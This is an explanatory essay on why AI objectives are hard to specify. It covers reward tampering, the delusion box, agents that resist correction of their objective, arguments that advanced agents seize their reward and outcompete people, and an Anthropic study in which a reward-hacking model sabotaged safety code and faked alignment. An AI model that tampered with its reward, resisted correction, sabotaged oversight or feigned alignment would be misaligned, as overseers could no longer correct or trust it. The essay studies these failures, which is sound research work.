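People can automate some of the search for bad specifications. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built checkers that look for risky operations, such as division, and try to prove that the dangerous case can't occur. If the proof fails, they flag the statement for review. Other checkers look for concrete values that make the theorem false, or for a contradiction among its hypotheses. When one of these succeeds, it produces a proof, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

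These tools can't check whether a consistent, provable statement is the one its author intended. To test for this, the researchers gave language models the English problem, the Lean statement and a description of one type of error, and asked whether the error was present. On a set of 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were much better at detecting missing conditions than mistranslations. At that level of accuracy, the models can direct human reviewers to suspicious statements but can't replace the reviewers.

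Human reviewers make mistakes too, and the audit appears to contain one. Its main example of a missing hypothesis is a textbook exercise about vector spaces, whose Lean version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues state that the theorem requires this condition. But the theorem also holds for infinite-dimensional spaces given the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept and Lean's library uses. The Lean version is therefore true, though more general than the exercise and perhaps a little harder.

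An engineer can also test a program's contract by submitting deliberately useless programs, such as one that always returns 0 or an empty list, to the verifier. If the verifier accepts any of them, the contract is too weak. This test can miss loopholes, since a contract that rules out the obvious useless programs may still allow one that nobody thought to try.

If a model writes both the specification and the program, it can make the task easier by weakening the specification. Freezing the specification beforehand prevents this, and comparator does so for theorems by comparing the solution with the challenge file. But freezing a specification also preserves its mistakes, so someone has to check it before training starts. Adding a specification checker to the reward would give the model something new to exploit, and a language model used as that checker would be much easier to fool than a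 kernel.

### A shorter text to get right

Proof helps most when the statement is much shorter than the proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, has announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude and released as about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that no human could check it all, but that the organisation behind Lean ran it through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day. The hypothesis takes one sentence to state, and mathematicians have studied it for more than 150 years. They can examine that sentence and the definitions it relies on, and let the kernels check the 17 million lines.

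The kernels are also small programs that many people share. When the Lean developers fix a bug, the fix protects every theorem checked with the new version. Proof therefore greatly shrinks the measurement gap, although events in the summer of 2026 showed that the gap had not closed. Proof also makes what the model has learned to pursue less important. A model that would rather find a bug than prove a theorem still can't get a false theorem past a sound checker, but it may carry the habit of looking for bugs into tasks that have no such checker.

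The specification gap has no comparable fix that works across tasks. Every new task needs its own specification, and a correct one for sorting doesn't help with compression. Writing a specification can also be hard. Tan notes that when mathematicians set out to verify a recent theorem of Peter Scholze's in Lean, a team of experts took a month just to translate the statement of the key intermediate result.

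Proof therefore reduces the problem more for some tasks than for others. For the Collatz conjecture or a sorting program, a few lines express the whole goal, and checking those lines is far easier than checking the solution. For a large piece of software, a specification that covered everything users care about might be nearly as long as the program and just as likely to contain mistakes.

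## Why is a goal about the world not the same as a reward that can be measured?

A proof checker can read the whole of a proof, but no program can read the whole of a room. The cleaning robot's reward program receives an image from a camera, and that image depends on the lens and whatever is in front of it as well as on the dust. The robot can influence all of these, so its actions can affect its reward along three causal paths:

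- action → dust on the floor → camera image → reward
- action → camera lens → camera image → reward
- action → reward program → reward

A cleaning robot can increase its reward by removing the dust, covering the camera, or rewriting the software that calculates the reward. Only removing the dust serves the intended goal, but a robot that simply maximises reward will do whatever yields the most reward.

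Everitt and colleagues use diagrams of this kind to work out what an agent has a reason to influence. Something can be worth influencing only if it lies on a chain of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward, and even then there may be no incentive, depending on the details. They distinguish *reward function tampering*, which changes the program, from *input tampering*, which corrupts what the program reads. They look for designs in which tampering gains the agent nothing, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences, such as isolating or encrypting the reward process.

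### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what a highly intelligent agent would do if it could choose its own observations. They imagined a *delusion box* between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the environment and a small program to the box. The environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. The box starts with a program that leaves observations unchanged.

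Ring and Orseau compared four agents with different utility functions. All four are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it, but it is useful for studying what an agent would do if its intelligence were not a limitation.

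The *reinforcement-learning agent* maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, which averages to P·r + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better once

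P > 1 / (2 − r).

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, it will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, the figure is 91%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this sure.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose an honest delivery takes ten steps, but a sequence of three camera images would count as proof of delivery. If the agent thinks there is a probability P that a box exists which would let it fake those images, using the box is worth at least P/2³, while the honest delivery is worth at most 1/2¹⁰. The agent will therefore use the box even if P is only 1%.

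The *prediction-seeking agent* gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation. It programs the box to produce something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, so its predictions are always correct.

Only the *knowledge-seeking agent* avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns little from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this only for a version that already knows the true environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly. A knowledge-seeking agent would be of little use for cleaning, because it values a clean floor only as a source of information.

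Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", because not all of the arguments are rigorous proofs. But the three failures clearly share a cause, since the reward, the goal and the predictions are all defined over observations, which the agent controls.

An agent with a delusion box might still be dangerous to people. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can change the agent's code, which gives even an agent with a guaranteed reward something to lose. In a special case where the agent can fake its reward but still see its surroundings, they argue that its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. A goal-seeking agent might first try to reach a safe state before using the box, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

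### Judging plans by the present objective

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that predicts what will happen under each plan and scores that prediction with its current objective, rather than predicting what its reward program will output later. Everitt and colleagues trace the same idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on self-modifying programs.

In their notation, Sₜ is the state of the world at step t and Θₜ is the reward program's settings at that step. An ordinary agent planning at step k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps. The redesigned agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), with the settings fixed at their present values. If the robot considers rewriting its program so that every room scores 1, it still evaluates that plan with its present program, which gives the resulting dirty room a low score.

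Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small gridworld that contains rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the program's settings directly.

| How the agent plans | What the best policy does |
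|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Changes the settings to reward both objects, then collects both |
| Uses the present settings and plans for the effects of any later change | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Uses the present settings and ignores the effects of any later change | Allows the correction and gathers diamonds |

The agent in the middle row never tampers, but it protects a faulty objective from correction. A correction would make its future self stop gathering rocks, which is a loss under its current objective. The agent in the last row avoids this because it plans as if it will always control its own future actions, so it has no reason to prevent or seek a correction.

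These results depend on assumptions a designer could easily overlook. The reward program must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can inspect the program, the agent may gain by changing it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate. The score must also depend on the state of the world and not on the settings themselves.

### A utility function over a world model

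Fixing the settings removes the incentive to rewrite the program, but it may not remove the incentive to tamper with the camera. If the current program scores predicted camera images, a plan to cover the lens with a picture of a clean floor still gets the maximum score.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he evaluates that belief. A delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were would not serve that concern.

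His worked example has three on-off variables, s, r and v. The agent can see s and v but not r, and it earns 1 at each step if it guesses r correctly. It can also replace both observations with any values. The variables follow a fixed rule, except that s comes out wrong 1% of the time. Since r always copies the previous value of s, an agent that watches s always knows r. If it replaces its observations, it has to extrapolate from the last values it saw, and the errors accumulate. After 100 steps, it would guess r correctly only about two-thirds of the time. The agent's model predicts this loss, so the agent leaves its observations alone.

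Hibbard offers examples and not a general proof, and he notes that the incentive to keep observing disappears in a fully predictable environment once the model is accurate. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more general version. An agent whose utility depends only on the state of the world behind the delusion has no incentive to delude itself, whereas a utility defined as received reward strongly favours it. ("Wireheading" is an older term for this kind of tampering, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and neglected to eat.)

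The effect of each design on the cleaning robot is as follows:

| What the robot maximises | Cleaning the floor | Covering the lens | Rewriting the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's future output | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| The present program's score for predicted images | Pays | Pays | No gain |
| The present program's score for the predicted floor | Pays | No gain if the model is right about the floor | No gain |

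The condition in the last row is demanding because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the reward program has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and a learned model might store them as a long list of unlabelled numbers. One model could represent 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If retraining replaced one with the other, the same reward program would start to reward dirt. An agent could also game such a program by entering a belief state that the program misinterprets.

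The utility function can assign value to the dust only if the model represents it. If designers train the model only to predict camera images, tracking the dust improves its predictions only where the dust could affect some future image, so the model may omit dust that is permanently out of view.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that a model-based utility function needs an accurate model, but he replies that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This reply is less reassuring when the error is about the objective. Designers will probably notice if a robot confuses a pistol with a hair dryer, but a robot whose model treats "clean floor" and "clean image" as the same thing can work perfectly for years, until it has a chance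 to produce a clean image without cleaning the floor.

Input tampering can also recur in the evidence an agent uses to learn what people want. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that are uncertain about the intended reward and learn about it from user feedback. Under their assumptions, such an agent can't gain by making the feedback misleading, but it can gain by making it more informative. Their example is an agent that forcibly interrogates the user. The designers also have to supply the rule for interpreting feedback, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the rule from its data. If the rule is wrong, the agent may ignore a genuine correction.

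Everitt and colleagues mention a solution that needs no world model. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably achieves the goal, a reward program with access to the whole history of actions could reward only that sequence. But anyone who could write this program would find it easier to program the actions directly.

### How would you define a diamond?

The gridworld has a cell type called "diamond", so the designers can refer to diamonds without defining them. In a well-known thought experiment, an agent must maximise the amount of diamond in the real world, where there is no such built-in type. This goal avoids disputes about human values because diamond has a simple chemical definition as a crystal of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others.

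This definition is exact, but it refers to carbon atoms, and the agent needs some way to find them in its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions and images, to match with structures in its learned model. He acknowledges that the match may fail because no structure fits or because several do.

Finding atoms in the agent's model once is not enough either, because the agent may later replace that model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an *ontology* is the agent's model of what exists and what states it can be in. The paper imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model that may not refer to atoms, so its utility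 function no longer has a definite value.

Smaller discoveries cause the same difficulty. Suppose the agent's first model treats all carbon atoms as identical, and the agent later learns that some have an extra neutron. It then has to decide whether a crystal of the heavier atoms is diamond. Chemists would say yes, but the original definition doesn't contain the answer, because its author was using a model that didn't distinguish between the two kinds of atom.

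De Blanc proposes a way to translate the utility function automatically. His program searches for two maps, one from the new model to the old and one back. If you translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, you should get nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the original model. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. The program adjusts the maps step by step to reduce the total mismatch, then scores each new state using the utilities of the old states it corresponds to.

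He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best maps the program found match them up like this:

| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching cell in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |

The translated goal is to stand in cell 5, the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. This case is easy because the agent can sense when it is at an end of the corridor, which links the old goal to the new one. If the goal had been to stand in the old cell 2, which looks exactly like the old cell 3, the same maps would give a utility of 1 to the new cell 2 and about 0.5 to the new cell 3. No observation could show whether this was right. A goal about diamond buried deep in a planet is more like this harder case.

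De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. Even in the corridor, the program reached several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs.

As he notes, an agent can avoid ontological crises if its utility depends only on its sensor readings, because these keep their meaning when the model changes. But such a utility also makes a delusion box attractive, because sensor readings are easy to fake. A goal defined over objects in the world is harder to fake but may not survive a change of model. Choosing a basic physical quantity as the goal might make it easier to translate into a new model, but people rarely want a physical quantity for its own sake.

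John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) extends the difficulty to human goals. People care about things as they appear in their own models of the world, such as the happiness of a stranger they will never meet. An AI system's model might be more accurate than theirs and still contain no variable that corresponds to what they care about. Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't solve this. If an AI system shows someone pictures of two possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide in a distant country, the person may rank the worlds equally because the pictures don't show the genocide. Anyone trying to define human values mathematically would also have to deal with this problem.

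### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of the reward if designers, instead of defining what they want, rewarded it whenever they were satisfied and let it work out why.

For the cleaning robot, the argument starts with two hypotheses, that the reward depends on the floor or that it depends on the image that reaches the reward program. Both fit all the data equally well as long as nobody interferes with the camera. The robot can test them by holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens. This wastes a little time if the reward depends on the floor but reveals a permanent source of maximum reward if it depends on the image, so a rational planner will try it. The robot will find that the image hypothesis is correct,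 because the reward program reads the image. More reward data of the same kind can't teach the robot that its designers meant the floor. Cohen and colleagues make this point about the reward signal itself. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied people, and "no observation can refute that".

Once the agent controls its reward, it endangers people because it can still use more resources to make that control slightly more secure. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving them none for activities like growing food.

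The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses, plans rationally when it is uncertain, and has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended. It also assumes that the agent loses little by testing hypotheses, that its possible actions include some way of taking control, and that it can defeat people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the assumption about actions doesn't hold for simple systems with restricted actions, though internet access could make many complex actions available. A utility function over a world model is meant to make the assumption about built-in preferences false.

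The argument also assumes that the agent infers a goal from its rewards and then plans how to achieve it. Alex Turner disputes this account of training in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that common training methods do not naturally produce such agents.

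His reason is clearest in *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a network's parameters θ after each action roughly according to

change in θ ∝ R · ∇ log π(a | s).

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action a more likely in state s, and R is the reward that followed. (Many versions subtract a baseline from R, so that below-average results make an action less likely.) The reward determines how strongly training reinforces what the network just did. The network doesn't have to represent or predict the reward. If the robot never covers the lens during training, that action is never reinforced, however much reward it would have received. The robot may just learn to go to dusty places and clean them.

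Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay concerns "model-free" policy gradient methods, in which the agent learns without planning through a model of its environment. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that plans, and such an agent can work out, without ever trying it, that covering the lens would increase its reward. The two arguments are therefore largely about different systems. People disagree about how many systems fall into each group. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

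It is hard to tell whether language models value reward itself. Developers often train them with policy gradient methods, but the models can also plan in their written reasoning, and they have read a great deal about tests and graders. A model that writes the expected answer into its code has exploited a gap in the measurement, but it may not value reward for its own sake, since the habit could have formed in the way Turner describes. The experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which o3 came to put satisfying the grader above following human instructions, is closer to his definition. It is evidence that a trained model can come to favour whatever it thinks the grader will reward, even if the training method doesn't make this inevitable.

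### The wrong goal from the right reward

If Turner is right, correcting the reward isn't enough to determine the goal, because the reward only reinforces behaviour that occurs in training. Goal misgeneralization can therefore still happen, as it did with the robot that learned to head for the bin.

Making an agent more capable does not necessarily make it behave better. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world changes and a learned model of the reward. If the agent fails in new conditions because it predicts the world badly, a better world model will probably help. But if its reward model is biased, a better world model may make its behavior worse, because the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

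More varied training does help. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used video games that generate new levels automatically, and found that varying the position of the true goal could reduce the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines why ordinary training may still miss rare cases. Suppose a clean room earns a reward of 1, and the dust is by the bin in 99 of every 100 training rooms and by the window in the other.

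| | Dust by the bin (99 rooms) | Dust by the window (1 room) | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that seeks dust | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot that seeks the bin | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Training usually aims to maximise average reward and stops when the result is close to the maximum. If it stops within 2% of the maximum, it may well produce the robot that seeks the bin. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible reward in a room and the reward the robot gets there. Training that minimises the largest regret over all rooms would reject this robot, even though the room that reveals the problem is rare.

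The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary random sampling, though they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. The guarantee also requires that the reward be correct in every room and that the designers include rooms where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. If they always put the dust in the same place, both robots have zero regret.

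### What else a model learns when it learns to hack

Training on an exploitable reward can teach a model more than how to exploit it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick was to end the program early with a code that signals success, so the tests appear to pass. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew could be cheated.

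The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of other misbehaviour that the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs, in ways that would make cheating harder to detect. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning in half of the responses involved pretending to be aligned to hide other aims.

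The set-up partly explains this result, because the researchers told the model about the exploits and chose tasks where those exploits worked. So the experiment can't show how often ordinary training has the same effect. Standard safety training afterwards made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Adding a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable reduced the model's wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks and the exploits and their rewards were the same. The researchers think the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat weakened this association. If they are right, what the model learned depended on what cheating meant in context, which a formal objective that records only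 which programs passed cannot express.

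## Can an objective be derived from physical law?

A cleaning robot can cover its camera or rewrite its reward program, but no optimiser, however capable, can break the law of conservation of energy. An objective derived from such a law therefore seems to leave no loophole, which makes it attractive to anyone worried about gaming.

A physical law holds in every possible course of events. A robot that cleans the room conserves energy, and so does a robot that sets fire to the curtains. A reward for obeying the law would give both robots the same full score, so it is trivial in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

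An objective can guide a robot only if it ranks some physically possible outcomes above others. Designers could take a quantity from a physical law, such as energy, and tell the robot to use as little of it as possible. The instruction to minimise energy use comes from the designers rather than the law, and the robot can follow it by switching itself off.

Many proposals use *entropy*, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. In bits, it is

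H = −Σ p · log₂ p,

summed over the possible outcomes. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The formula contains the probabilities but not the outcomes themselves. A room that is 90% likely to be clean has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and so does a room that is 90% likely to be dirty.

### Keeping the future open

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that intelligent behaviour might come from a force that pushes a system towards states with more varied futures. For a system in state X, they consider every path it might take over the next τ seconds and define

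S(X) = −k ∫ Pr(path | X) · ln Pr(path | X),

where the integral covers all these paths and k is Boltzmann's constant, which sets the units. The force is

F = T · ∇S(X).

It pushes in the direction in which S rises fastest, and T determines its strength.

For example, imagine a walker in a corridor of five cells that steps left or right at random, except that at either end it has to turn back. Over two steps, a walker in the middle cell has four equally likely paths, which is 2 bits of entropy. A walker in an end cell has only two paths, or 1 bit, and a walker in either of the other two cells has 1.5 bits. The force would push the walker towards the middle.

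In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a particle in a box moved to the centre, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it. A disc too big to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which freed a third disc inside. Two discs in separate compartments together pulled on both ends of a string and brought an object within reach. None of these systems had a reward for balancing, using tools or cooperating.

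These results are impressive for such a short formula, but the researchers made choices that the formula left open. They set T and τ, and interesting behaviour appeared only when both were large enough for the system. They also decided which parts the force would act on, such as the cart but not the pole. In the string puzzle, they chose masses and drag forces that made pulling together much more effective than pulling alone.

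Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the formula can't explain the box or the pole. If the random noise has the same size everywhere, each step adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system starts, so S is the same for every state and the force is zero. The same thing happens in the corridor if a walker at the end is equally likely to stay put or turn back, instead of having to turn back. It then has two options in every cell, so all five cells have 2 bits and nothing pushes it towards the middle.

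Kappen allows that variables hidden from the observer might explain the tool and string puzzles. A further problem is that, in continuous time, S is infinite unless measured relative to a reference motion. Kappen points out that Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify one.

Wissner-Gross and Freer offer the force as a model of adaptive behaviour, not as a safe goal for AI. It would be a worrying goal because a varied set of disasters would score as highly as an equally varied set of good outcomes, and anyone who might switch the robot off would reduce its possible futures. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest viewing agents driven by such forces as "competing to consume future histories". Inside Science described the idea as intelligence stemming from an "impulse to seize control of future events". Designers could instead have the robot keep people's options open, which might be a better goal,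 but the formula does not determine whose futures to count.

### The dark room

The *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, holds that living things act to keep their surprise low. Surprise here means the improbability of an observation o under the agent's model of the world, −ln p(o). This is usually too hard to calculate, so the theory uses a quantity called *free energy*, which *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives as

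F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o).

Here s stands for the hidden causes of the observation, and q(s) for the agent's beliefs about them. D measures how far these beliefs are from those that ideal reasoning would produce. D is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprise. An agent can reduce F by improving its beliefs or by acting to bring about the observations it expects. *Active inference* is a theory of agents that do both.

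Critics of the free-energy principle object that the best way to avoid surprise is to sit in a dark, silent room, yet animals play and explore. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, speaking as a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher, respectively.

Friston replies by distinguishing two kinds of entropy. H(s) is the entropy of the sensations alone, and it is low in the dark. H(s | m) is the average surprise under the agent's own model m, and it can be high in the dark if the model predicts light. The table shows how much an agent's behaviour depends on what it expects:

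| Probability the agent gives to darkness | Surprise in the dark | Surprise in the light | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.01 bits | Light |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | Neither |
| 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 6.6 bits | Darkness |

This does get the agent out of the dark room, but only because the expectation works as a reward. In fact, designers can turn any reward R over a finite set of observations into an expectation by setting

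p(o) = e^R(o) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise is then ln Z − R(o). Since ln Z is the same for every observation, the least surprising observation is the one with the highest reward. A robot that minimises surprise could therefore have almost any goal, including a dirty room.

The expectation also has to stay fixed as the agent learns. Suppose an agent has seen light 99 times and darkness once, and estimates probabilities by counting. If it then spends 900 moments in the dark, it will assign darkness a probability of 90%. Darkness now produces only 0.15 bits of surprise, while light produces 3.3 bits, so the agent has a reason to stay in the dark.

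Active inference avoids the dark-room problem by giving the agent preferences, in the form of prior beliefs about what it will observe. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows that the minimum of free energy depends on whether the agent has such preferences, and credits them with solving the problem. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the problem a misapprehension about the word "surprise", and gives an aversion to dehydration as an example of a belief that natural selection could build in.

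That answer is reasonable for animals. Friston says the principle describes creatures that exist, including some that live in caves. He accepts that this is a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection. But natural selection has not given a cleaning robot an expectation of clean floors, so its designers have to supply one.

Thornton makes a similar point with four imaginary robots that film football matches. All four minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently, so they react differently when a blob of pink pixels appears in the image. The first tries to sharpen the blob's edges and crashes into a barrier. The second expects images made of blobs and does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth knows enough about football to recognise that the blob is a pink elephant on the pitch, and it flees.

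Friston answers that only one of these robots would have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objects that somebody must first specify the robot's job and the averaging period. Friston replies that the job is simply to minimise free energy over time. This may be defensible as an account of survival, but the robots' owners want footage of a match. A robot that expected darkness and sat in a cupboard would have very little free energy but would not film the match.

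Experiments show that minimising surprise can still be useful. *SMiRL* (2019) describes agents that earn more reward in states that are familiar from earlier in the same episode. In unstable environments, they have to learn skills to stay in familiar states. But *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) formally defines a "dark room" as a state whose observations have the lowest possible entropy, and an agent that only minimises surprise can get stuck in one.

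*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that minimising surprise works best in chaotic environments and maximising it works best in calm ones. Its agent chooses between the two by checking which moves entropy further from the level a random agent would produce. If a physical principle determined the right objective, we would expect it to determine at least whether to minimise or maximise surprise.

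Surprise also depends on observations, so the measurement gap remains. A robot that expects to see a clean floor can reduce its surprise by holding a photograph of one in front of its camera instead of cleaning.

### Would a living machine hack its reward?

*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) attributes reward hacking to the kind of machine an agent runs on as well as to its objective. On this view, entropy itself drives living things. Random fluctuations in their bodies help to produce their actions, within constraints set by their structure and history. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations to run its code exactly. An agent simulated on it has no motivation except the objective in its code, so it has no reason not to hack its reward. Kiefer expects the tendency to hack to get stronger as the agent's model of itself and the world improves.

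Kiefer cites *empowerment* as a central example of motivation through constrained entropy. An agent maximises the mutual information between its actions A and the resulting states S:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A).

If a robot can choose among four doors to four different rooms, its empowerment can be as high as 2 bits. If someone locks all the doors, its empowerment falls to zero. The robot therefore has an incentive to avoid being locked in, but no incentive to clean any of the rooms.

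The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments, so nobody has compared reward hacking in a digital agent and a "living" machine. Living things also provide some evidence against the claim. Kiefer notes that people take drugs to stimulate their pleasure centres, and that direct brain stimulation can be addictive. Kiefer considers this pathological in humans, whereas a pure reward maximiser would have no reason to do anything else. That may be a real difference, but the human examples still show that an agent's having its own motivation does not reliably prevent reward hacking.

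Even if Kiefer is right about the hardware, that does not determine what goal a system will have. Kiefer treats specific values as constraints on entropy, and concedes that plankton would count as "deeply aligned" with people. Agreement on anything more specific depends on factors such as culture and learning history, so a robot made of the right material would still need to be taught about clean rooms.

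The paper also discusses the more practical idea of keeping variables near a target instead of maximising anything, though the designers choose the target. Kiefer remarks that a "paperclip stabilizer" might be less threatening than a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible.

### Moral rules in thermodynamic terms

Other proposals apply the language of thermodynamics directly to ethics. Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, defines the "ethical entropy" of an agent with possible goals g₁, g₂ and so on as

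S = −Σ p(gᵢ) · ln p(gᵢ),

and claims that it tends to rise during training unless developers do continuous "alignment work". An agent with a single goal has an ethical entropy of zero, which Fadli describes as perfect alignment "if that goal is the intended one". That condition contains the whole specification problem. The CoastRunners boat, which pursued green blocks and nothing else, would have had an ethical entropy of about zero.

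In Fadli's simulation of a model with 7 billion parameters, run over 20 trials, ethical entropy rose from 0.32 to an average of 1.69 without alignment work and fell to zero with it. But the simulation did not involve a real language model. It used the paper's own equation, in which alignment work reduces entropy, so it shows only what that equation implies. The statistics also look wrong. The paper gives a t-statistic (a measure of how clearly two groups differ) of 14.2, but its reported averages and standard deviations give about 7.

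An informal version of "thermodynamic alignment" rewards a society or AI system for efficient, coherent complexity and penalises the entropy it produces as waste. It also sets the score to minus infinity if any individual's internal entropy passes a critical limit, and treats any plan that ends another agent's consciousness as invalid. These may be good rules, but they are moral rules the author added by hand. Thermodynamics does not prevent torture or murder, and writing "minus infinity" into a formula does not make an act physically impossible. Someone also has to measure each person's internal entropy, and the AI system could interfere with the instruments.

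The same proposal assumes that deception must eventually fail because the total energy needed to maintain a lie grows with time. But if that total grows at a steady rate, the lie requires only constant power, which an ordinary electricity supply can provide indefinitely. It also isn't clear that lying takes extra energy, since storing "the floor is clean" takes the same number of bits whether or not the floor is clean.

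### Definable or desirable?

*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) argues that nobody has found a final goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable. Ordinary tasks such as winning a chess game have clear goals because their context and duration are limited. A well-defined goal for the whole future would have to specify how all particles should be arranged at the end of time. But time may have no clear end, and an arrangement reached earlier would not usually last.

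Designers could instead give every possible arrangement a score for goodness. Most of these arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, so human experience gives little guidance on how to score them. Concepts such as "good" and "meaningful" come from human evolution, and a superintelligent system might find no rigorous definition for them. Tegmark imagines a system whose goal is to get as many souls as possible into heaven, but which discovers that there are no souls.

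Some physical quantities do seem definable. Tegmark rejects entropy straight away, because maximising it leads towards a uniform, unchanging universe. He then lists five more candidates, but spells out the drawback only for consciousness. The other results in the table are plausible guesses:

| Quantity to maximise | What an optimiser might do |
|---|---|
| The share of matter that forms one organism, such as humans or a bacterium | Fill the universe with that organism, however it lives |
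| Causal entropy, the measure proposed by Wissner-Gross and Freer | Protect its own options against anyone who might restrict them |
| The AI system's ability to predict the future | Remove unpredictable things, including people |
| The computing capacity of the universe | Turn all available matter into computers |
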